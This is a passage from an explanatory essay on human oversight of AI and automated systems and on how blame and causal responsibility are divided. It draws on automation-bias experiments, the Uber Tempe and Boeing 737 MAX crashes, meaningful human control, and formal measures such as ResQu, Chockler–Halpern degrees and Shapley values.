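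Some people still followed their assistant after feedback showed that it had been wrong. In the first experiment, which had 123 students, some saw their assistant argue for a wrong answer four times in a row. It still persuaded 61% of them on a fifth question, although they later rated it as often wrong. Jones and colleagues had picked a question each student was unsure about, and about 40% would have switched by chance. They had also told the model to be as persuasive as it could, which the designers of a grid assistant presumably would not do.

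Grid operators rarely get feedback of this kind. If an operator cuts power to a district to protect a line, the line doesn't overheat, and the cut looks justified whether or not it was needed. A company would have to create the feedback itself, for instance by recalculating each recommendation the next day from checked data and showing the operator the result.

A second opinion from other AI models can help as well. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them seriously wrong. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the confidence interval runs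 from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight. The method depends on the models making different mistakes, so it would not have helped in the grid company's case, where three more assistants reading the same database would all have shown green.

The layout of the screen can also affect whether people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Sterz and colleagues suspect that supervisors who must file a report after each override will avoid overriding. A company that asks for a written reason only when operators reject the AI's advice therefore encourages them to accept it, even if it has a good use for the reasons.

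### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies from around the world and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it, and then submit that case for public review.

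Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one designed to be fair. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight, which the EU's AI Act relies on for high-risk systems, is not enough on its own to prevent discrimination.

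Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, because operators in some studies did catch the machine's errors, and that better design can make catching them more likely. In one method, the machine produces a set of answers that has a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the machine decides, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people who choose only from the set are more accurate. The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble those used to calibrate the machine, so it wouldn't have revealed that a line limit was out of date.

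Gaube and colleagues answer differently, arguing that oversight doesn't have to mean one person watching a screen. Their slower layers of oversight resemble the institutional checks that Green wants. Neither reply really disputes that a policy achieves little if it only requires a human to review the output, and neither refutes Green's demand for evidence in advance.

A fairer objection is that Green compares supervisors with an ideal, when the alternatives are an unsupervised machine or an unaided person. Either may be worse than a supervised AI system, as the pathologists' improved results suggest. This supports using the system with a supervisor, but it doesn't justify blaming the supervisor for errors that careful people are known to miss.

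### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the companies behind it, while the nearest human takes the blame.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, and they stalled the aircraft. Public attention focused on their mistakes, although years of reliable automation had given them little practice at this kind of flying.

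The crumple zone metaphor describes who gets blamed but not how much of the blame they deserve, since a person in that position may also have been careless.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the car's system did.

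| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The system switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The system recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, and the system began to slow the car and sounded an alarm |
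| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

Uber's engineers hadn't designed the system to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. The engineers had added the pause to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms, and they relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. But the system gave no alarm during the pause. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

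Vasquez had been looking down for about a third of the trip, and police found that her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and too little action against their complacency. It faulted Arizona for lax oversight of testing. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the operators.

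In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Nobody else faced criminal charges.

Vasquez is not clearly an innocent scapegoat. Watching the road was nearly her whole job, she had a working brake pedal, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. Boredom excuses a wandering mind better than it excuses choosing to stream a show. But researchers had known for decades that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, and Uber's managers could have acted on that without time pressure. The prosecution was unfair because it addressed her failure but not the company's, which investigators had also found.

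### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in the two 737 MAX crashes have a much stronger excuse. Boeing had added MCAS, conventional software without machine learning that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors, and it would activate again after the pilots had countered it. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals, with the FAA's agreement. Extra training on MCAS would have made the aircraft harder to sell.

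Boeing assumed that pilots would treat a faulty activation as a runaway stabiliser, a known problem, and respond within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who couldn't hold the nose up. All 189 people on board died. Boeing then reminded airlines of the stabiliser procedure. The following March, an Ethiopian Airlines crew cut power to the tail motor as the procedure required, but the aircraft was going too fast for them to turn the tail's control wheel by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

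Some American politicians and commentators blamed the pilots' training, and Boeing's chief executive suggested that the crews had not fully followed its procedures. These criticisms had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. American and French investigators also thought that the Ethiopian report said too little about the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce engine power. But because it took a third pilot to diagnose the fault, the crashes are weak evidence that the two-pilot crews were incompetent.

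The captains of the two Boeing 737 MAX planes that crashed had "final authority" over their aircraft, as aviation rules require. They also had two switches that cut power to the motor used by MCAS, the software that pushed the planes' noses down. But the Lion Air crew didn't know MCAS existed. A company that withholds such knowledge removes one of the conditions for blaming the operator, even if the rules give the operator final authority. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The only individual to stand trial over it, a former chief technical pilot, was acquitted.

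### Workers who defend decisions they didn't make

Office workers can become crumple zones too, if they have to justify an AI system's decision to a customer or a manager. The European Commission reports that participants interviewed in the hiring and lending experiment put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to override the AI system. Without such guidance, a loan officer will find it harder to justify overriding the advice than following it, because they can cite only their own judgement and can't say that everyone does the same.

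A second supervisor doesn't necessarily help. Gaube and colleagues analyzed the case of an AI hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of earlier research, describes "invisible" work in which people fill gaps left by poor coordination with AI systems. Journalists, for example, check AI output and reconcile its contradictions. This work can count against them. If staff quietly correct nine errors, managers see a reliable system, and the tenth error looks like a lapse by whoever missed it. Logging the corrections would give workers some evidence in their defence.

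### Meaningful human control

One response is to design the whole system so that people can fairly answer for it. *Meaningful human control* began as a demand in debates about autonomous weapons, where critics complained that nobody had defined it. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons relevant to the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with temperature and not humidity. The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of its capabilities and possible effects.

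In the winter power cut, the assistant tracked the number in the database when it should have tracked the state of the cable. More surprisingly, the tracing condition may have been met, because the manager knew that the database ran behind and perhaps understood the danger well enough, even though the operator didn't. A system can therefore satisfy this condition even when the person at the desk doesn't understand the danger. The condition helps identify who should answer for what happened, but meaningful human control doesn't guarantee that the supervisor is treated fairly.

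Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four design properties. The table pairs each property with a failure from the cases above and a check a company or regulator could try.

| Property | What it requires | A failure | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Clear limits on where the system can work and where it ought to | Uber tested on public roads a system that didn't expect people away from crossings | Give the system cases from outside its limits and see whether it stops |
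| Compatible representations | People and the AI system have a matching picture of the task and of each other's limits | The Lion Air crew didn't know that MCAS existed | Pause a simulation and ask operators what the system knows and will do next |
| Ability and authority | People can act on the responsibility they have | Uber's car sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before impact | Plant wrong advice in drills and count how often crews reject it in time |
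| Links to human decisions | Decision-makers know their responsibility, and others can trace effects back to them | The night operator couldn't tell who had accepted the database's delays | Choose an old recommendation and ask who approved the data and design behind it |

The checks on limits and on links are the easiest because they need only test cases and records, but they can miss the moral part of a property. Engineers can restrict a car to certain streets, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that people disagree about moral reasons, so the boundary of where a system ought to operate will remain unclear. For example, an operator protecting a region's grid from collapse and a resident who depends on a breathing machine may want the assistant to respond to different concerns.

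Drills would produce a number, but someone still has to decide what number is good enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer no ready-made metrics. They regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient. They also treat each property as a matter of degree, and leave how much is enough to a close study of each setting. Crews in a drill also expect tricks, so they will probably catch more errors than they would on an ordinary shift at four in the morning.

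A drill may be more useful for judging blame than for certifying that a supervisor has control. Suppose the grid company had put ten night crews through a simulated storm in which one limit was outdated, and eight had accepted the assistant's advice. The company would then have had little basis for disciplining the operator who did the same in January, and good reason to ask the manager why the assistant was still in service.

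## How much of a joint outcome is due to the human?

If eight crews in ten would have accepted the same wrong advice, the operator who accepted it in January seems to have added little to the decision. Several researchers have tried to quantify this contribution as causal responsibility, but their methods can give very different answers for the same decision.

### The ResQu score

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents a measure that suits a control room especially well because it was designed for a person working with an automated system. The measure is based on how well someone could predict the final action from the machine's part alone, and it attributes whatever remains unpredictable to the human.

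They measure unpredictability as *entropy*, a quantity from information theory counted in bits. To find the entropy of a choice, multiply the probability p of each option by log₂(1/p) and add the results. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit. If one option has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. At 99% and 1% it is 0.08 bits, and a choice with only one possible result has zero entropy.

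The score is a fraction:

human share = entropy left in the outcome after learning the machine's part ÷ total entropy of the outcome

"Outcome" here means the action that the person and the machine take, such as cutting the power, not any harm that follows. The machine's part includes the data it collected, its analysis and its choice of action. For an assistant that only recommends "cut" or "hold", the recommendation is enough to describe its part.

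Suppose the assistant recommends "cut" and "hold" equally often, and the operator departs from its advice at random 10% of the time. The final actions also split evenly, so their total entropy is 1 bit. After either recommendation, the operator follows it 90% of the time and takes the other action 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. The operator's share is therefore 0.47 ÷ 1, or 0.47. An operator who departs from the advice 1% of the time has a share of about 0.08.

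A company could calculate the same score from its logs. If X is the operator's action and Y the recommendation, the share is (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) ÷ H(X), where H stands for entropy and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the four possible combinations. In the example, the combinations have probabilities of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, which gives (1.47 − 1) ÷ 1 and so 0.47 again. (Two later papers on the model print H(X) in place of H(Y) in the top line, which is a slip.)

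### Coin-tossers and rubber stamps

An operator who ignores the assistant and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, because the recommendation doesn't help predict the action. An operator who always does the opposite of the recommendation scores 0, because the recommendation predicts the action perfectly.

| How often the operator departs from the advice | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
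| 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| 10% of the time | 0.47 |
| 50% of the time (a coin toss) | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

When Douer and Meyer calculate scores for particular systems, they assume a rational person who departs from the advice only for good reason, which excludes anyone who decides by tossing a coin. That assumption may not hold for logs from a real control room. An operator who accepts every recommendation unread scores 0, and so does one who checks every recommendation and finds it correct, though only the second would have stopped a bad one.

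The score also depends on how often the assistant recommends each action. An operator who rejects one in ten "cut" recommendations and follows every "hold" scores 0.24 if half of the recommendations are to cut, but 0.06 if only one in a hundred is to cut. Since the formula attributes all the remaining uncertainty to the human, a faulty switch that sometimes failed to open would raise the operator's share. Douer and Meyer rule this out by assuming that the human's part is the only random part of the system.

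They also assume that the person and the machine behave consistently over time. That assumption fails if the operator is still learning or the assistant has just been updated, and the company would have to recalculate the score once their behavior had stabilized.

### Better machines, smaller shares

Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a person. The person and the machine each have some evidence that the other lacks, such as the object's appearance or its radio signals. Each has a *sensitivity*, a measure of how well it can tell real targets from things that resemble them.

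When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's share of the outcome falls below 20%, and at three times it is close to 0%. When the person has a similar advantage over the machine, the person's share is close to 100%. When they are equally sensitive, the person's share is 40–60% if both are highly sensitive and 60–80% if both are poor, because the person has little reason to rely on a poor machine.

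These results assume that the person and the machine's designers agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. If they disagree strongly, the person should rely less on the machine, even a very good one. In one calculation with a machine three times as sensitive as the person, the person's share was under 10% when the person and the designers had similar priorities and 40–50% when their priorities were very different. Likewise, an operator who worried more about the homes should rely less on a grid assistant designed to cut power at the slightest doubt, and would then have a larger share in the outcome.

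Douer and Meyer's calculation supports their conclusion that a rule requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because the human may have the final word and still contribute almost nothing. They also find that approving an action beforehand and watching with the power to stop it can give the human the same share, but this result depends on leaving time out of the model. A supervisor with three seconds to intervene doesn't have the same influence as one whose approval the machine must wait for.

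### Students, rectangles and a red light

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether a model of a perfectly rational person describes real people. Students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. Each student saw a rectangle and had to decide whether it was an intact item or a defective one, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. Students lost two points for missing a defective item and one for rejecting an intact one.

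In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with a good system, which was right 87% of the time, and a poor one, which was right 69% of the time. The task was hard for half of the students because the lengths of the two batches overlapped a lot. In the second experiment, all 30 students did the hard task with two sensitive systems, one of which was so sensitive that it also flagged 65% of the intact items.

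The "measured" column below shows the formula's results for what the students did after a practice round. The "felt" column gives their average answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, to three questions about their own contribution.

| Task | System | Computed share | Measured share | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
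| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Good | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Sensitive, with many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six groups, the correlation between computed and measured shares was 0.98, and between measured and felt shares it was 0.943. Both correlations are based on only six group averages, so they are weak evidence that the model can predict what one person will do.

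The model's predictions were least accurate for students who had a hard task and a good system. These students relied on what they saw themselves far more than they should have, and did worse than if they had followed the system's light. Their extra share of the outcome consisted largely of mistakes, which a company would have mistaken for good supervision if it had treated a high score as proof of it.

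The students' sense of responsibility also depended more on how good the system seemed than on how much they had actually contributed. Operators who sincerely describe who made a decision may therefore be partly judging the software.

### Two thousand litres of milk

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory has 30 milk containers, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the sensors short-circuits and signals that a full container is empty, and an operator who trusts the signal ruins the milk by flushing the container.

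An alert is correct 99.975% of the time. Operators have some idea of which containers they filled recently, and estimated that they would be right about a container nine times in ten. But even when an operator suspects a false alert, the chance that the container is empty is still 99.8%. Going to look costs the factory 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a full container costs 5,040 on average, so the expected cost is about 11 shekels for flushing and 748 for going to look. The cheapest policy is to follow every alert, in which case the alert completely determines the action and the operator's share is 0.

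The researchers told five people at the factory a story in which an operator obeyed a false alert on a busy morning and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the operator bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer thought the operator was fully responsible. When the loss was smaller and the alert more plausible, these three thought the operator was only partly responsible. Five people are too few to show a pattern, and the researchers call the answers anecdotal.

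Douer and colleagues see the managers' answers as a warning that operators may get the blame for trusting a machine they were right to trust. That worry is fair, but the managers also had a point. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full one normally lasts four hours. The supervisor said that the operator could have called to ask. A call would have been much easier than climbing a ladder, but the calculation includes only two options, flushing and going to look. The score of 0 is right if those were the operator's only options, but it may be wrong if the operator could also have called.

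### A score for one night

Inquiries are usually about single decisions, which an average over hundreds of alerts can't describe. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two further measures for single decisions. One is the person's share in forming the information behind the decision, and the other is how reasonable the decision was.

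In one example, a warning system reports a danger, but the person's evidence points strongly the other way. The probability of danger is 72% based on the system alone and 1% based on the person's evidence alone. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to the person's estimate than to the system's.

Douer and Meyer turn closeness into a share using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for two identical sets of probabilities and 1 for two that don't overlap. The combined estimate is 0.58 from the system's estimate and 0.16 from the person's. The person's share is 0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 0.16), or 79% when calculated from the unrounded distances.

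The person ignores the warning, and the danger turns out to be real. To judge whether ignoring it was reasonable, Douer and Meyer give each result a value: 10 for a correct decision, −10 for a false alarm and −20 for missing a real danger. With an 8% probability of danger, ignoring the warning has an expected value of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for heeding it. The reasonableness score is e raised to the expected value of the chosen action, divided by e raised to the expected value of the best action. Ignoring the warning was the best action, so it scores 1, and the person made no mistake even though they supplied most of the basis for a harmful decision.

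The reasonableness score is technically flawed because it depends on the units. In the example, heeding the warning scores e⁻¹⁶, which is practically 0. If the values were in hundreds of euros instead of euros, the same action would score e⁻⁰·¹⁶, or about 0.85. An investigator could therefore make a foolish decision look almost sensible by changing the units.

The night operator in the winter power cut had no evidence about the line except what the assistant supplied. The combined estimate would have been the same as the assistant's, so the operator's share of the information was 0. Accepting was probably reasonable, since a cascading failure is far worse than a needless cut. But both measures take the operator's information as given, so neither covers whether the operator should have rung the maintenance desk to get more.

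### One divided by k plus one

Calculating entropy requires probabilities, which investigators often lack. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern instead measure how far an act was from being decisive. Their *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that act.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. No single vote makes a difference, but if five of the other voters had switched sides, the score would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining supporters could have changed the result. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, k is 0 and each supporter's degree is 1. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews this definition and compares the account of causation behind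 it with the law's yes-or-no test for causes.

Suppose a circuit breaker opens only if the assistant recommends it and the operator approves. Either of them could have kept it closed, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. Now suppose each can open the breaker alone, and both do so at the same moment. Each one's act would have mattered only if the other had not acted, so k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2.

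This is a sensible measure of how critical each part is, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check that no single component can bring down a system. It doesn't work for dividing up a bill, because the degrees needn't add up to 1. Each of the five causes in the winter power cut, from the stale limit to the working switchgear, has a degree of 1, and so does the storm.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which people are responsible only if they had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome. If the operator and the assistant could each open the breaker alone and both did, neither could have prevented the power cut, so nobody is responsible for it. Some responsibility gaps may therefore result from using a yes-or-no definition in cases where, under a graded one, each party would be half responsible.

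The degree of responsibility can also depend on how the investigator models the problem. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Her degree of responsibility is 1 if the model includes the possibility that Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if it doesn't. Expert witnesses for opposing sides could therefore present different numbers, both correctly calculated.

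### Degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which accounts for what people knew. It is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live ammunition, and nobody knows which. The marksman who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

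If the operator in the power cut example thought there was a 2% chance that the line limit was out of date and the cut needless, the operator's degree of blame for a needless cut is 0.02 × 1, or 0.02. If the manager thought in the autumn that the slow database had a 40% chance of causing such a cut, the manager's degree of blame is 0.4. The manager is then twenty times as much to blame, even though both were equally necessary to what happened.

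These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be hard to establish. People rarely write down how likely they think a mistake is, and afterwards they have good reason to give a low figure. Chockler and Halpern also point out that a court may care less about what people believed than about what they should have believed. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor actually believed, but high if the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. The formula works equally well with either set of beliefs, so people have to decide which set to use before they apply it.

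### Shares that add up

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way of dividing the gains from cooperation, gives shares that add up to the total. Equal contributors get equal shares, and anyone who makes no difference gets nothing. With two parties, each one's share is the average of how much its conduct would have raised the chance of harm if the other party had behaved safely and how much it raised that chance given what the other party actually did.

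*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) analyzes a crash between two self-driving vehicles at a snowy junction. Neither vehicle braked. If they had, the first would still have failed to stop 20% of the time, and the second 60% of the time.

| Which vehicles drive on without braking | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
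| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The first vehicle's share is half of (0.6 − 0.12) plus half of (1 − 0.2), which is 0.64. The second's is half of (0.2 − 0.12) plus half of (1 − 0.6), which is 0.24. The first vehicle's share is larger because its brakes worked better, so not using them lost more safety. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that the snow would have caused a crash anyway.

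The same method can divide the winter power cut between the software firm and the operator, again with invented numbers. Suppose the firm could have reduced the chance of the needless cut from 100% to 10% by adding a check for out-of-date limits. The operator could have reduced it only to 70% by phoning the maintenance desk, which seldom answers within three minutes. Both precautions together would have reduced it to 7%. The firm's share is half of (0.7 − 0.07) plus half of (1 − 0.1), or about 0.77. The operator's is half of (0.1 − 0.07) plus half of (1 − 0.7), or about 0.17. The operator gets a small share because they could have done little to prevent the cut, which fits the principle that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability.

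Each party's share depends on what counts as behaving safely. Mu and Najib compare each party with one that does all it can to prevent the harm. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining how groups of AI agents behave, uses a baseline policy that the analyst has to choose. Most operators given three minutes would accept the advice. If that is the baseline for the night operator, the operator's share falls to 0 and the firm's rises to 0.9. Choosing a baseline is much like applying just culture's substitution test, and someone has to defend the choice before anyone can calculate the shares.

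The Shapley value also loses a distinction that the degree of responsibility keeps.

| Situation | Degree of responsibility (human, machine) | Shapley share (human, machine) |
|---|---|---|
| The harm needed both approvals | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Either alone would have caused it | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

An engineer deciding whether to add a second approval needs the first column of numbers. The second column would be more useful to an insurer splitting a cost.

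### Comparing with a human alone

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that Shapley shares tend to blame whoever does more of the work. They compare the joint system with a human working alone. They call an error *avoidable* if the human alone would not have made it, and *inevitable* otherwise.

The researchers tried this on chest X-rays, with an AI system that diagnosed pneumonia when it was confident and passed uncertain cases to a doctor. A stronger AI model stood in for the doctor. The joint system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones. The AI system had passed on only two of the cases with inevitable errors, and the researchers assign those two errors to the doctor. They assign the other 83 inevitable errors and all 73 avoidable ones to the AI system and whoever designed the rule for passing on cases.

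Blaming the AI system for the 83 errors is debatable, because asking the doctor would have changed nothing. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin accept that this may seem counterintuitive, but reply that a responsible system should ask for help when it might be useful. That duty is reasonable, but it makes the result a judgement about how the system ought to behave rather than about what caused the errors. Since an AI system can't answer for anything itself, the designer would in practice have to answer for 156 of the 158 errors. The figures also aren't evidence about real doctors, who make different mistakes from a neural network.

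Comparisons get harder when one decision leads to another. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) gives the example of an AI system and a clinician who take turns treating a patient with sepsis. To find the effect of one treatment, the method replaces it with another and lets the AI system and the clinician respond as they naturally would have. In the control room, if the assistant had recommended waiting, the operator might have had time to call the maintenance desk. Some of the effect of the assistant's bad advice came from the operator not making that call.

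### Who supplied the human's part?

Recent work on writing has exposed a further weakness in information measures. *Value Over Language Model* (2026) describes a score for the human contribution to a text written with AI. The score compares how unpredictable the text is to a language model with and without the human's input. If a text carries 1,000 bits of information without the prompt and 400 with it, the prompt accounts for 600, and the human's share is 60%.

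*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) tested this kind of score and found that the same articles could average 85% human or 15% human, depending on whether the evaluator saw the full prompt or only what the user had typed. A prompt can contain pasted material or may have been written by another AI system. If the evaluator can't rule that out, any estimate from the transcript alone will, in the worst case, be off by at least half of the contribution in question.

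Suppose an operator at a grid company rejects an AI assistant's advice because a second AI tool on another screen disagrees. The ResQu formula would attribute the rejection to the human unless it treated the second tool as part of the machine. To measure its operators' contribution, the company therefore has to record where they got their information as well as what they did.

### From a share to blame or payment

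Even a perfect measure of causal share would not settle who is to blame. The person who ignored the warning supplied 79% of the information and did nothing wrong. Chockler and Halpern say their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter to moral judgement. Mu and Najib likewise say they aren't trying to formalise moral responsibility.

A low human share doesn't identify who else is to blame. If an operator scores 0.08, the other 92% belongs to the machine's part of the decision. In the winter power cut, that part includes a forgotten database entry, a missing software check and a manager's choice to go ahead. The ResQu model doesn't represent the people behind these separately. A Shapley calculation can include them, but each person added changes the shares and needs a separate baseline.

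Different rules decide who pays damages, and some of them, such as an employer's liability for its staff, don't depend on how much of the harm the payer caused. Juries that divide damages by percentage consider how badly each party behaved as well as what it caused. A person's causal share could be evidence in such a case, but a court that used it as their share of the damages would make people pay for influencing the outcome even if they had been careful.

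The measures are more useful for testing claims about control. If a grid company tells its regulator that a human decides every power cut, but the human share calculated from its logs is 0.02, the regulator has good reason to ask what the human contributes. There may be a satisfactory answer, since a careful operator with an excellent assistant would also score close to 0. The regulator could check whether the operator is careful by planting wrong advice in a drill. It should not promise to excuse every operator with a low score, because the easiest way to get a low score is to accept all of the assistant's advice.

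## Whom do people blame when a human and an AI err together?

Managers, jurors and newspaper readers decide whom to blame without calculating anyone's causal share. Researchers mostly study these decisions with *vignettes*, short invented stories about something that went wrong. Each participant reads one version and rates the people or machines in it, and researchers compare ratings across versions to see which details matter. The method isolates the effects of details well, but participants know that nobody was really hurt and have nothing at stake.

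### Sharing a mistake with an AI system

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 US residents. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications in a two-member team with either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, but the story didn't say which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (all on the partner) to 100 (all on the employee). In some versions, they imagined that they were the employee.

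| Experiment (participants) | The mistake | The employee | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 (602) | Falsified finances, leading to loans customers couldn't afford | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 (296) | Loans customers couldn't afford | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
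| 4 (601) | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The employee's share was about 10 points higher with an AI partner than with a human one, and the difference was similar for a filing error and for falsified finances. Nyilasy and colleagues explain that people see workplace AI systems as "constrained implementers" that work within limits set by others, and so see the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden the decision.

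The second experiment offers some support. Participants also rated how autonomous each team member was, and these ratings accounted statistically for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the scores differed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because participants rated autonomy just after assigning responsibility, on the same kind of slider, and some may have made the second answer fit the first. In the fourth experiment, participants thought the AI system had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this belief didn't predict how they divided responsibility.

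Participants also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In the falsified finances case in the second experiment, the scores varied about twice as much with an AI partner as with a human one. People seem to split responsibility roughly in half between two colleagues by default, but have no shared default for a person and a machine. In the first experiment, participants with an AI partner still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI system.

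Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as correct because the stories gave no reason to favour either side, but this is debatable. If an AI system can't be morally responsible, as Porter and colleagues hold, its half has to go to some person or organisation, and the slider didn't include the bank that bought the system or the firm that built it.

### Two drivers in one car

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) reports five studies of cars with a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated the human and the machine separately, which, unlike a slider, can show whether people blame the human more or the machine less. In the most important version, the main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian, the backup failed to step in,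 and the pedestrian died.

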